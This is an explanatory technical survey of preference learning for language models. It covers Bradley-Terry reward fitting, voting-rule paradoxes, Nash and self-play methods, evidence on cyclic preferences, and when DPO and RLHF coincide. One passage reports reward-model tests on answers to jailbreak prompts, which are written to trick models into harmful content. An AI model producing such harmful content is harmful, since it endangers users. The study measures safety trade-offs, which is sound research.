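The Bradley-Terry fit can rank responses differently from their average values even when every majority preference matches the order of those averages. Suppose the three annotators who favour A value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the other two value them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4, in the same order as the majorities, but the fit puts B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context. The Bradley-Terry fit does recover it when the hidden context acts as the same kind of random noise on every response. Income doesn't act this way, because it matters a great deal for some responses and hardly at all for others.

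Pairwise labels can even hide disagreement. If half of a population ranks A over B over C and the other half has the reverse order, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half ranks B over A over C and the other half reverses that. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the mix of preferences in a population requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise comparisons.

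Annotators who understand how votes are counted can also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. If two of the three people who favour A falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's win over C shrinks from 5–0 to 3–2. B's average win rate falls to 0.5, and A comes first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for these effects in a data set from Anthropic, in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful content. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of pairs. One trained only on the harmlessness labels did so in 3.7%, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1%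 of pairs.

Distributional preference learning addresses conflicting preferences by predicting a range of scores for each response. A wide range suggests that the labels came from conflicting standards. When one version ranked answers by the bottom of the range (the 1st percentile), it preferred the harmful answer in 13.4% of pairs. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The study measured how reward models scored fixed answers and did not train a chatbot on the scores.

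### Training on preference probabilities

Several methods avoid a reward altogether and work with the probability that people prefer one response to another. Each needs something to compare the policy's responses with. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced, uses a fixed competitor μ. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, give its objective as

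$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term of IPO's objective is the policy's win rate against μ, which cannot exceed 1. A Bradley-Terry reward is unbounded, so when annotators all agree, the fitted reward gap can outweigh any KL penalty. In practice, IPO trains on fixed pairs, like DPO. IPO's squared loss pulls the gap between the two responses' log-probability ratios towards 1/(2β), whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

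IPO doesn't necessarily favour A in the five-annotator example. If μ gives A, B and C equal probability, IPO ranks them as the Borda count does, with B winning 63% of its comparisons and A 57%, counting a tie as half a win. A has the higher win rate only if μ gives C a probability below 20%.

Nash learning from human feedback, proposed by Munos and colleagues, replaces the fixed competitor with the most dangerous one:

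$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a two-stage method. The developer first fits a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. The developer then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither can raise its win rate by changing. For the five annotators, the equilibrium policy always answers A, which wins at least half its comparisons against any policy. For the three-way cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time.

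Liu and colleagues prove that without ties or a KL penalty, the Nash policy always gives a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote, so the policy always gives the fourth. When there is no Condorcet winner, the policy has to mix its answers, which they see as a way to preserve minority preferences. The five-annotator example lacks that protection because the Nash policy always gives A, even though two of the five rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Whether to choose the Condorcet winner or the Borda winner is an old dispute about voting, and developers take a position on it when they choose a training method.

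Self-play methods search for the equilibrium by having a policy compete with its own responses. In self-play preference optimisation, the ideal update for each round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big)$$

where η sets the step size. The policy gives more probability to responses that often beat its current ones. Starting from equal shares for the five annotators, B gains on A at first, because it always beats C. C's share shrinks, and once it is below 20%, A has the higher win rate and begins to catch up. A eventually takes over. In a three-way cycle, unequal shares can keep circling under this rule, since a policy that often answers A makes C more successful. Averaging the policies over rounds, or adding a penalty for moving too far, can prevent this.

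Comparing responses in pairs also takes more computation. A reward model scores 16 responses in 16 passes, but a model that reads two responses together needs 120 passes to compare them all. The General Preference Model avoids this by giving each response a list of numbers, v. It computes the preference between two responses as vᵢᵀWvⱼ, where W is a matrix chosen so that swapping the responses flips the sign. This formula can represent cycles, but Huang and colleagues prove that a list of any fixed length cannot represent every cycle together with a response that beats all its members. They therefore add an ordinary reward difference to the formula. With a small Gemma model, they report a gain of 1.23% on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. Their direct tests of cycles used synthetic data, so the results don't show how often people's preferences need the extra term.

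### The case for win rate

Whatever a developer trains on, the trained policies still need a common measure. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only measure grounded in preference data. They set two conditions. With one prompt, one response and one opposing response, the measure must rise with the probability that people prefer the response. It must also weight everything by how often it occurs, so that a response the policy gives 30% of the time contributes 30% of the result, and likewise for prompts and for the opponent's responses. They prove that every measure meeting both conditions has the form

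$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0}\big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where π₀ is the opponent and h is any increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. If h takes the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, it is the average reward minus a constant, so RLHF optimises a kind of win rate too. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs fails the second condition, because the policy might almost never produce those responses.

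DPO does not optimise win rate in this sense, since its loss can improve while the win rate gets worse. But Zhang and Ranganath also find that methods which do optimise win rate perform worse in practice than the theory suggests. These methods are hard to optimise, and optimisation success predicted the results better than the choice of objective did. A comparison of DPO with a Nash method could therefore mostly reflect how well each was trained.

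Their theorem doesn't specify the opponent, and the choice of opponent can reverse a result. If the five annotators judge one policy that always answers A and another that always answers B, the A policy wins 60% of the time against a baseline that always answers C, and the B policy wins 100%. But when the two policies are compared directly, the A policy wins 60% of the time. The two tests could not disagree like this if the Bradley-Terry model held. When it fails, a leaderboard that compares every model with one baseline can rank the loser of a direct comparison first.

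### How often real preferences are cyclic

Theory gives no clear answer on whether preferences that fit no single reward matter in practice, because it depends on how people's rankings vary. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings over three responses produce a cycle. They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, if at least three annotators draw their rankings independently from a model in which no response is overwhelmingly better than the others. But this may be a single cycle among responses that a good policy would never give.

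Ordinary preference data can't settle the question either. A data set with two responses per prompt cannot contain a cycle within a prompt. InstructGPT's contractors ranked several responses at once, which rules out cycles within one person's answers. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) notes that even weak forms of transitivity are hard to test when most pairs have never been compared. Failing to find cycles is also poor evidence that none exist. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore proposes a test that presumes a violation until the data rule it out. Toyoda tries the test only on simulated data, with 100 to 900 comparisons of every pair.

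The best human evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analysed 15,001 votes on 32 models and found that 4.2% of the variation in the models' log-odds was cyclic, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). A single score per model cannot fully account for these votes, but the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, where an even vote carries 1 bit. The finding weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half wins.

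*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger sample of 1.8 million votes and found a different fault: votes between related models are more one-sided than the models' scores imply. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Correcting for this produced a ranking almost identical to the original, with a correlation of 0.9999. More flexible statistical models, including a general preference model that can represent cycles, improved predictions of held-out votes by at most about 0.02% and did worse on pairs of language models that were not in their training data.

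These results favour keeping a single score, at least for ranking models. Reward models, however, score answers to one prompt. Averaging over many prompts could hide cycles within a prompt, or create cycles that no prompt contains. Bakshi and colleagues looked for their effect in human judgements of summaries, and found that votes between two summaries from the same policy were 1.17 times as decisive as expected. The effect did not hold up in the training split alone, and they consider the question unresolved. The source of the votes may also matter. *Inclusion Arena* (2025), which collects votes inside real apps, reports data that look closer to a simple ranking than Chatbot Arena's, judging by a plot of two fitted numbers per model.

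Cycles are easier to find when the judges are machines or separate criteria. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of long answers and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *ELSPR* (2025) suggests that cycles arise when answers are too close in quality to tell apart or are better in different respects. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters, and found a cycle among language models in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A subject counted if any three measures produced even one cycle, so this result doesn't show that most comparisons are cyclic.

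Some reported intransitivity involves no cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a stricter condition than the absence of cycles and found significant violations in every combination of model and data set. Under this condition, if people usually choose A over B and B over C, they must choose A over C at least as often as they make the more frequent of those two choices. The five annotators violate it because all of them prefer B to C but only 60% prefer A to C.

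The right remedy depends on the cause of the violation. Xing constructs a case in which everyone agrees that A is best, then B, then C. People easily see that B is better than C, but the difference between A and C is hard to notice. The majority ranks every pair correctly, yet the Bradley-Terry fit still puts B first. The pattern resembles that of the five annotators, although here nobody disagrees about values. A voting rule wouldn't help in this case, but giving annotators more time or better tools could.

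When no single reward fits because annotators disagree, a developer can still use a scalar reward by giving the reward model the annotator's identity as an input. Each of the five annotators has a consistent ranking, so a separate reward for each would fit perfectly. This works for a system that adapts to its user, but the developer still has to combine the rewards if the system must give everyone the same answer.

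### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

A reward can also be too limited for a single person with consistent wishes. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Its designer doesn't mind which colour it uses, as long as it uses the same one in both rooms. The buttons don't affect where the agent goes, so a policy's total reward is the value of its choice in the first room plus the value of its choice in the second. The two matching policies (red-red and blue-blue) therefore have the same combined total as the two mixed ones (red-blue and blue-red), so no choice of rewards can make both matching policies score higher than both mixed ones.

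A task can be stated as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that each of these forms includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient procedures that find a suitable Markov reward or show that none exists.

One solution is to let the reward depend on past events. If the state includes the last button pressed, the designer can reward a match. A reward machine does this systematically, with a small program that tracks what has happened and selects the reward that applies. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and found none that was both more expressive than all the rest and easy to optimise with current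 methods. Reward machines, formulas in temporal logic and long-run average rewards can each express some task that the other two cannot.

This limit matters little for a chatbot that gives one reply, because the reward model scores the reply as a whole. It can reward consistent spelling, for example, which a sum of separate scores for each word could not do. The limit matters again when developers add up rewards over the turns of a conversation or the steps of an agent's work. People who compare complete runs can express a preference for consistency, but an algorithm that fits their choices with a sum of step-by-step rewards will not capture that preference unless the state records enough of the past.

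### Role norms as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether reward and preference methods should target human preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a choice alone doesn't show why someone made it. Some values may also have no common scale, so a person torn between honesty and kindness may be unable to rank two answers. This violates the completeness axiom behind utility functions, but a forced choice still records a preference. Like Lambert, they note that preferences change over time and with context.

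One proposal is to align each system with the norms of its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A tutor and a general-purpose assistant would then be held to different standards. Reward learning would remain suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off one of their values against another.

If an assistant should follow the standard for its role even when users prefer otherwise, a benchmark would have to measure whether its responses meet that standard. A win rate can't measure this when users prefer a response that breaches the standard. A student may prefer a finished essay to a hint, for example, although a tutor should give the hint. The most useful test cases would be those where the user's preference and the standard conflict. Judges would need to know the standard and be free to answer that two responses are both acceptable, or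 that they can't be ranked. The benchmark would report results for each role separately, and would also need evidence that the people affected had accepted the standard.

A defender of preferences can reply that this doesn't solve the problem of disagreement, because people can also disagree about standards. If five stakeholders rank three draft standards, their votes can conflict in the same ways as votes on three responses, including by forming a cycle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour agreement over adding up votes, but if people fail to agree, a developer still needs a rule for deciding. The defender can also point out that "this answer meets the standard better than that one" is itself a comparison, and that a developer can fit a reward model to such comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object to treating a judgement about a norm as if it were someone's overall preference. To distinguish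 the two, a data set's builders would have to record which question the annotators answered as well as which response won.

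## When preference optimisation and reward learning are equivalent

RLHF and DPO fit comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss, but RLHF uses it to train a reward model, while DPO uses it to train the policy directly. Under certain conditions the two methods have the same solution, so if they produce different policies, at least one of those conditions does not hold.

### The derivation of DPO

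The derivation starts from the RLHF objective for a prompt x, which is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If π can be any distribution over responses, the best policy has a simple formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

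Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x), called the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, use the formula to rewrite the objective as

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective.

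For responses A, B and C from the earlier example, with β = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |

Z is the sum of the fourth column, 2.79. The optimal policy scores log 2.79, or 1.03, on the objective. Best-of-two sampling scores 0.97, and always answering A scores 0.39.

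For a language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to compute. RLHF therefore approaches π* by reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues instead solve the formula for the reward by taking logarithms and rearranging:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is still unknown, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the second term cancels:

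$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

This expresses people's preferences in terms of two policies, with no separate reward. The last step is to put the policy being trained, π_θ, in place of π* and to look for the one that makes the observed labels most probable. If r̂ stands for the implicit reward of π_θ, this means minimising the loss

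$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\sum\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In the example, the implicit rewards of 0.97, −0.03 and −1.03 are 1 apart, like the true rewards. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z, or 1.03. DPO training on labels in which A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time and A beats C 88% of the time would therefore converge to probabilities of 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18. RLHF would reach the same policy from the reward model fitted earlier, whose scores were 1, 0 and −1, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy.

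Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO loses no generality by this change of variables. Among reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one can be written as an implicit reward, the one for which the sum of π_ref × exp(r/β) over all responses equals 1. DPO thus fixes the constant that a reward model leaves free, but this doesn't make scores comparable between prompts. Z(x) is larger on prompts where the reference policy already does well, so a response with a given true reward gets a lower implicit reward there.

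The derivation also shows that DPO's update for each pair is proportional to σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)). This weight is 0.5 for every pair at the start, when the policy equals the reference policy, and it shrinks as the policy learns the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler loss without this weight could make the model degenerate.

### Conditions for equivalence

Showing that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy requires much less than showing that this policy is the best one under people's true rewards.

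In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that preference optimisation and reward learning have the same solutions if the reward models and the policies can represent the same set of rewards, and if training finds the exact optimum. With a reference policy, the set of available policies must also contain the solution. The proof uses the fact that the best fit to a data set is the same whether the unknown is written as a reward or as a policy. It doesn't assume a particular number of labels, or that people follow the Bradley-Terry model.

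RLHF and DPO can therefore produce the same bad result. For the five annotators who disagreed about A, B and C, the Bradley-Terry fit gave B the highest score, although a majority preferred A to B. With the usual reference policy and β = 1, both methods would produce B 54% of the time, A 27% and C 19%.

The shared solution is the best policy under the true rewards only if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are enough of them. The comparisons must also cover the relevant responses, and the models must be able to represent the true reward and the optimal policy.

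Missing coverage is easy to overlook because it doesn't raise the loss. If annotators compare A with B but never see C, the labels fix the ratio between the probabilities of A and B but don't determine C's share. A policy that gives C 90% of the time, A 6.4% and B 3.6% has exactly the same DPO loss as the optimal policy. In RLHF, the labels don't determine C's score either, but a reasonable estimate from the reward model limits the error. Any score for C between the true values of 0 and 2 leads to a policy that gives C between 18% and 62% of the time, because the KL penalty applies to every response the policy produces. Swamy and colleagues cite a proof by Song and colleagues that methods like DPO need better coverage than RLHF for this reason.

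Real data sets often have only one comparison per prompt, so both methods rely on the network to generalise from similar prompts. If a reward model and a policy generalise differently, they can rank new responses in different orders even after fitting the training data equally well.

### When one of the models is too limited

Real networks may be unable to represent the true reward or the optimal policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares how well preference optimisation and reward learning perform in each case. It assumes unlimited Bradley-Terry data and perfect optimisation, and scores a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

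Suppose the trained policy is a small network that has to give B and C the same probability. With unlimited data, RLHF first learns the true rewards and then finds the best policy available, which gives A 54% of the time and B and C 23% each. DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons. The policy can't match all of them, so the result depends on which comparisons are most common. If nearly all of them are between A and B, DPO gives A 48% of the time. If nearly all are between A and C, it gives A 60% of the time. Both policies score lower on the objective than RLHF's.

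DPO has the advantage instead if the policy is unrestricted but the reward model has to score B and C equally. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted reward model scores A 1.42 higher than B and C. RLHF then produces A 51% of the time, B 18% and C 31%, so C is more common than B even though people prefer B. DPO, which doesn't use the reward model, still finds the optimal policy.

The table gives the general results. In online DPO, the developer collects labels during training on new pairs of responses, which may come from the current policy. Shi and colleagues assume that these labels follow people's true preferences, so online DPO gets information that the other two methods don't have.

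| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy model represent the optimal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both find the optimal policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can do worse, even online |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the optimal policy; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No, and both can represent the same rewards | RLHF and DPO do equally well; online DPO can beat both |
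| No | No, and one can represent more rewards than the other | Either RLHF or DPO can win |

It is hard to know which row applies to a real system. InstructGPT had a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy, which Shi and colleagues cite as a clear difference in capacity. This suggests that the reward model was the weaker of the two. But a reward may be much simpler than the policy that maximises it, so a small reward model could be accurate while a large policy still falls short.

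Shi and colleagues also found a case where RLHF needs fewer labels than DPO, even though both models can represent the right answer. In their example, only k of a response's d features affect its reward. With n labels, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while reward learning that exploits the sparsity has error at most proportional to √(k log d / n). Ignoring constant factors, with 10,000 features, 10 relevant ones and 100,000 labels, these bounds are 0.1 for DPO and 0.03 for reward learning. DPO's bound falls faster as n grows, so the proven advantage in this example disappears after about a million labels. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, object that the result depends on an unusual form of reward model and a fitting method designed for that reward.

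### Why two stages can still win

Swamy and colleagues try to explain why developers often get better results from methods that train a reward model and use it to score new responses than from methods that train only on the original preference pairs. This doesn't match the equivalence theorem. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels it was fitted to, and sampling new responses from the policy adds no human judgements.

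They first checked that the gap remained after they removed other differences. They used Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. The reward models and policies were trained from the same starting model on the same human comparisons. Both methods used the DPO loss, so that the optimiser could not explain the result. For the two-stage method, they drew 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, scored them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new training pair. Only the training pairs changed. The two-stage policies still won more often when GPT-4o judged the summaries. Training on pairs scored by the reward model also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without additional human labels.

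Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations. Almost tripling the number of prompts used in the second stage barely improved the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra samples make a good policy easier to find even when the original data already determine it. They also tested whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data, but the second round still improved the DPO policy when they trained everything on pairs from a single model, labelled by GPT-4o. Failure to stay close to the reference policy could not be the whole explanation either, because both methods used the same penalty.

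The surviving explanation is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one, which computer scientists call a generation-verification gap. In a maze, for example, a rule that recognises a successful route only has to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to produce the right turn at every junction. Swamy and colleagues argue that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO has to search all policies, including many that fit the labels but don't correspond to any simple reward.

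They prove that DPO would reach the same policy as RLHF if it could restrict its search in this way, provided that the reinforcement learning step finds the exact optimum. The only obvious way to impose this restriction on DPO is to train a reward model first. The argument doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, which doesn't specify which of several equally good fits a network will find or how much data it needs to find a good one.

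The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good at picking the best of N summaries as reward models of the same size as the policy, and that much larger ones were no better. We would expect this if the reward for a summary is simple. But it doesn't show directly that the policy is harder to learn, and Swamy and colleagues describe their explanation only as the one with the least evidence against it.

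### The dispute over the reference policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation of DPO contains a hidden assumption. They measure how strongly a policy favours the preferred response by

$$\delta_\pi = \log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi(y_l \mid x)$$

and claim that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if every comparison in the data satisfies

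$$\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If this condition fails, the reference policy favours the rejected response so strongly that even the optimal RLHF policy makes it at least as likely as the preferred one. Yang and colleagues say that the derivation is then invalid, because it assumes that the optimal policy agrees with people's preferences.

The example with A, B and C tests this claim. Raising β to 4 makes the condition fail for all three pairs. The optimal RLHF policy then has probabilities of 0.27, 0.32 and 0.41, so it gives C, the worst response, most often. Its implicit rewards, now four times the log-probability ratios, are 1.22, 0.22 and −0.78. Consecutive rewards still differ by 1, so they predict the same preference rates of 73%, 88% and 73%. The DPO loss therefore reaches its minimum at this policy, and the two methods agree even though the condition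 fails.

As Rafailov and colleagues point out, the formula that turns a policy into a reward holds for every reward function. No step of the derivation requires δ to be positive for the optimal policy. If people prefer y_w and it has the higher reward, the formula implies only that the optimal policy favours y_w more than the reference policy does, or δ_π* > δ_ref. Yang and colleagues mention this inequality but then formalise it as δ_π* > 0, which is a different condition.

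Their claim that the objectives differ seems to come from treating each noisy comparison as certain. They describe DPO as maximising δ_π − δ_ref, which would push the gap ever wider. That is correct if the same response wins every time. But under the Bradley-Terry model, B beats A in 27% of their comparisons, and those labels push the gap back. Shi and colleagues write the loss with both outcomes, weighted by how often they occur:

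$$-\,p\,\log\sigma\big(\beta(\delta_\pi - \delta_{\text{ref}})\big) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma\big(-\beta(\delta_\pi - \delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where p is the probability that people prefer the first response. This loss is lowest when β(δ_π − δ_ref) equals the true difference in reward, which is also what the optimal RLHF policy satisfies. If the data contain only one label for each pair, the gap can grow without limit, but so can the gap in a reward model fitted to the same labels. To find a difference between the methods, one has to give RLHF the true reward and DPO only the one-sided labels.

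Yang and colleagues also warn that DPO can get stuck at policies that favour the preferred response more than the reference policy does, but still favour the rejected response over it. They argue that the updates become too small to escape. In the example with β = 4, the optimal RLHF policy is in this region. Updates should stop there, because the effects of labels for and against each response cancel out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can also favour the rejected response, but see this as the right balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

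Their practical concern is still valid. A falling DPO loss doesn't show that the policy has come to favour the preferred responses, and with a strong KL penalty or a poor reference policy, the policy may never favour them. Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation, which adds a constraint that pushes the policy to give the preferred response the higher probability. This changes the objective that DPO shares with RLHF, so comparing their method with DPO means comparing two different objectives.

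It is also unclear whether a good policy should always give the preferred response a higher probability. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer responses tend to have lower probabilities. If the preferred response has 100 more tokens than the rejected one, and each extra token has a probability of one third, the extra length alone lowers δ by about 110. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.1, the condition requires δ_ref to be at least −10, so a good reference policy would fail it.

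### Implicit and explicit rewards on new data

DPO's implicit reward can score responses from any source, just as an ordinary reward model can. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares how accurately the two pick the response that people or GPT-4 preferred. The paper calls the ordinary kind an explicit reward model.

They trained explicit and implicit reward models from three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters, using one of three preference data sets at a time. They tested each reward model on held-out pairs from its training data set and on pairs from five other data sets. On the held-out pairs, the two kinds did about equally well, with the explicit reward ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other data sets, the explicit reward was ahead in more than 90% of experiments. Across five settings with shifted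 test data, the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by at most 7%.

The size of the gap varied. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, averaged 63.2% accuracy on other data sets with the implicit reward and 68.1% with the explicit one. For a Gemma model of the same size trained on Chatbot Arena votes, the figures were 64.3% and 65.3%. In a few cases the implicit reward was more accurate. It led by about one percentage point on two of the five other data sets when Lin and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma model on Chatbot Arena votes.

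Lin and colleagues also changed one thing at a time. In one test they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In another they kept the same prompts but took the responses from a different language model. The explicit reward was more accurate in both. After two further rounds of DPO on newly generated responses, a policy trained on pairs chosen using the explicit reward also won more comparisons with GPT-4 (13.9%) than one trained on pairs chosen using the implicit reward (11.1%).

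### Why implicit rewards fail on paraphrases

Razin and colleagues looked for the cause of this gap. Both kinds of reward model can start from the same language model and train on the same data with the same loss, differing only in how they compute the score. As a language model processes text, it produces a hidden representation, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An explicit reward model computes its score from the representation of the whole response, while an implicit reward model adds up the log-probability ratios of the individual tokens.

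This affects what the model learns from a comparison. If the representations stay fixed during training, one update on a pair changes the explicit reward of a new response in proportion to

$$\big\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_w - h_l \big\rangle$$

where h is the representation of a prompt and its response, and the brackets denote an inner product, which is larger when two lists of numbers point in similar directions. A new response gains reward if its representation is closer to that of the preferred response, even if it has no words in common with it. For an implicit reward, the change also depends on whether the individual tokens match. Raising the probability of one word can lower the probability of another that would have fitted in the same place. A paraphrase of a preferred response can therefore lose reward.

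Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for responses that are one token long. Each token has its own weights in the model's last layer. When the representations are fixed, training on a pair changes only the weights of its two tokens, because the loss depends on the difference between their log-probabilities, where the terms involving other tokens cancel. The implicit reward therefore cannot distinguish two tokens that are missing from the training data, and its accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if their representations reflect their meaning.

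In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues asked language models whether they agreed with a series of statements. The researchers wrote four responses that expressed agreement, which they labelled as preferred, and four that expressed disagreement. After training, the explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly, including on new statements. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit reward still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit reward's accuracy fell to about 2%.

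They then used ordinary data sets and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. UltraFeedback is a general set of prompts with preferences from GPT-4, and RewardMATH contains solutions to mathematics problems. To change the wording, they used paraphrases and French and Spanish translations for UltraFeedback, and the mathematics questions from RewardBench, a test of reward models, for RewardMATH.

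| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward accuracy | Implicit reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General prompts and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

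The explicit reward was better when the wording changed, as the theory predicts. But the implicit reward was almost 10 points better when models trained on UltraFeedback had to judge mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this. Lin and colleagues found the opposite in a similar test. When they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward was 83.0% accurate on RewardBench's reasoning questions and the implicit reward was 71.7% accurate. The two studies used different language models, and Razin and colleagues' average also includes questions from RewardMATH. Neither kind of reward is clearly better at judging an unfamiliar subject.

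Razin and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. An explicit reward model uses only the representation of the complete response, while an implicit reward depends on every intermediate point in the text. They trained explicit reward models on the intermediate representations and found that this difference didn't explain the gap. The reference policy in the implicit reward didn't explain it either when they tested removing it, although Swamy and colleagues had found that including it made the implicit reward somewhat less accurate.

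The most important explanation they reject is that an implicit reward has to learn to generate good answers as well as recognise them. They prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin m while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most exp(m/β). If the reference policy answers correctly once in a million attempts and m = β = 1, the trained policy need not answer correctly more than 2.7 times in a million.

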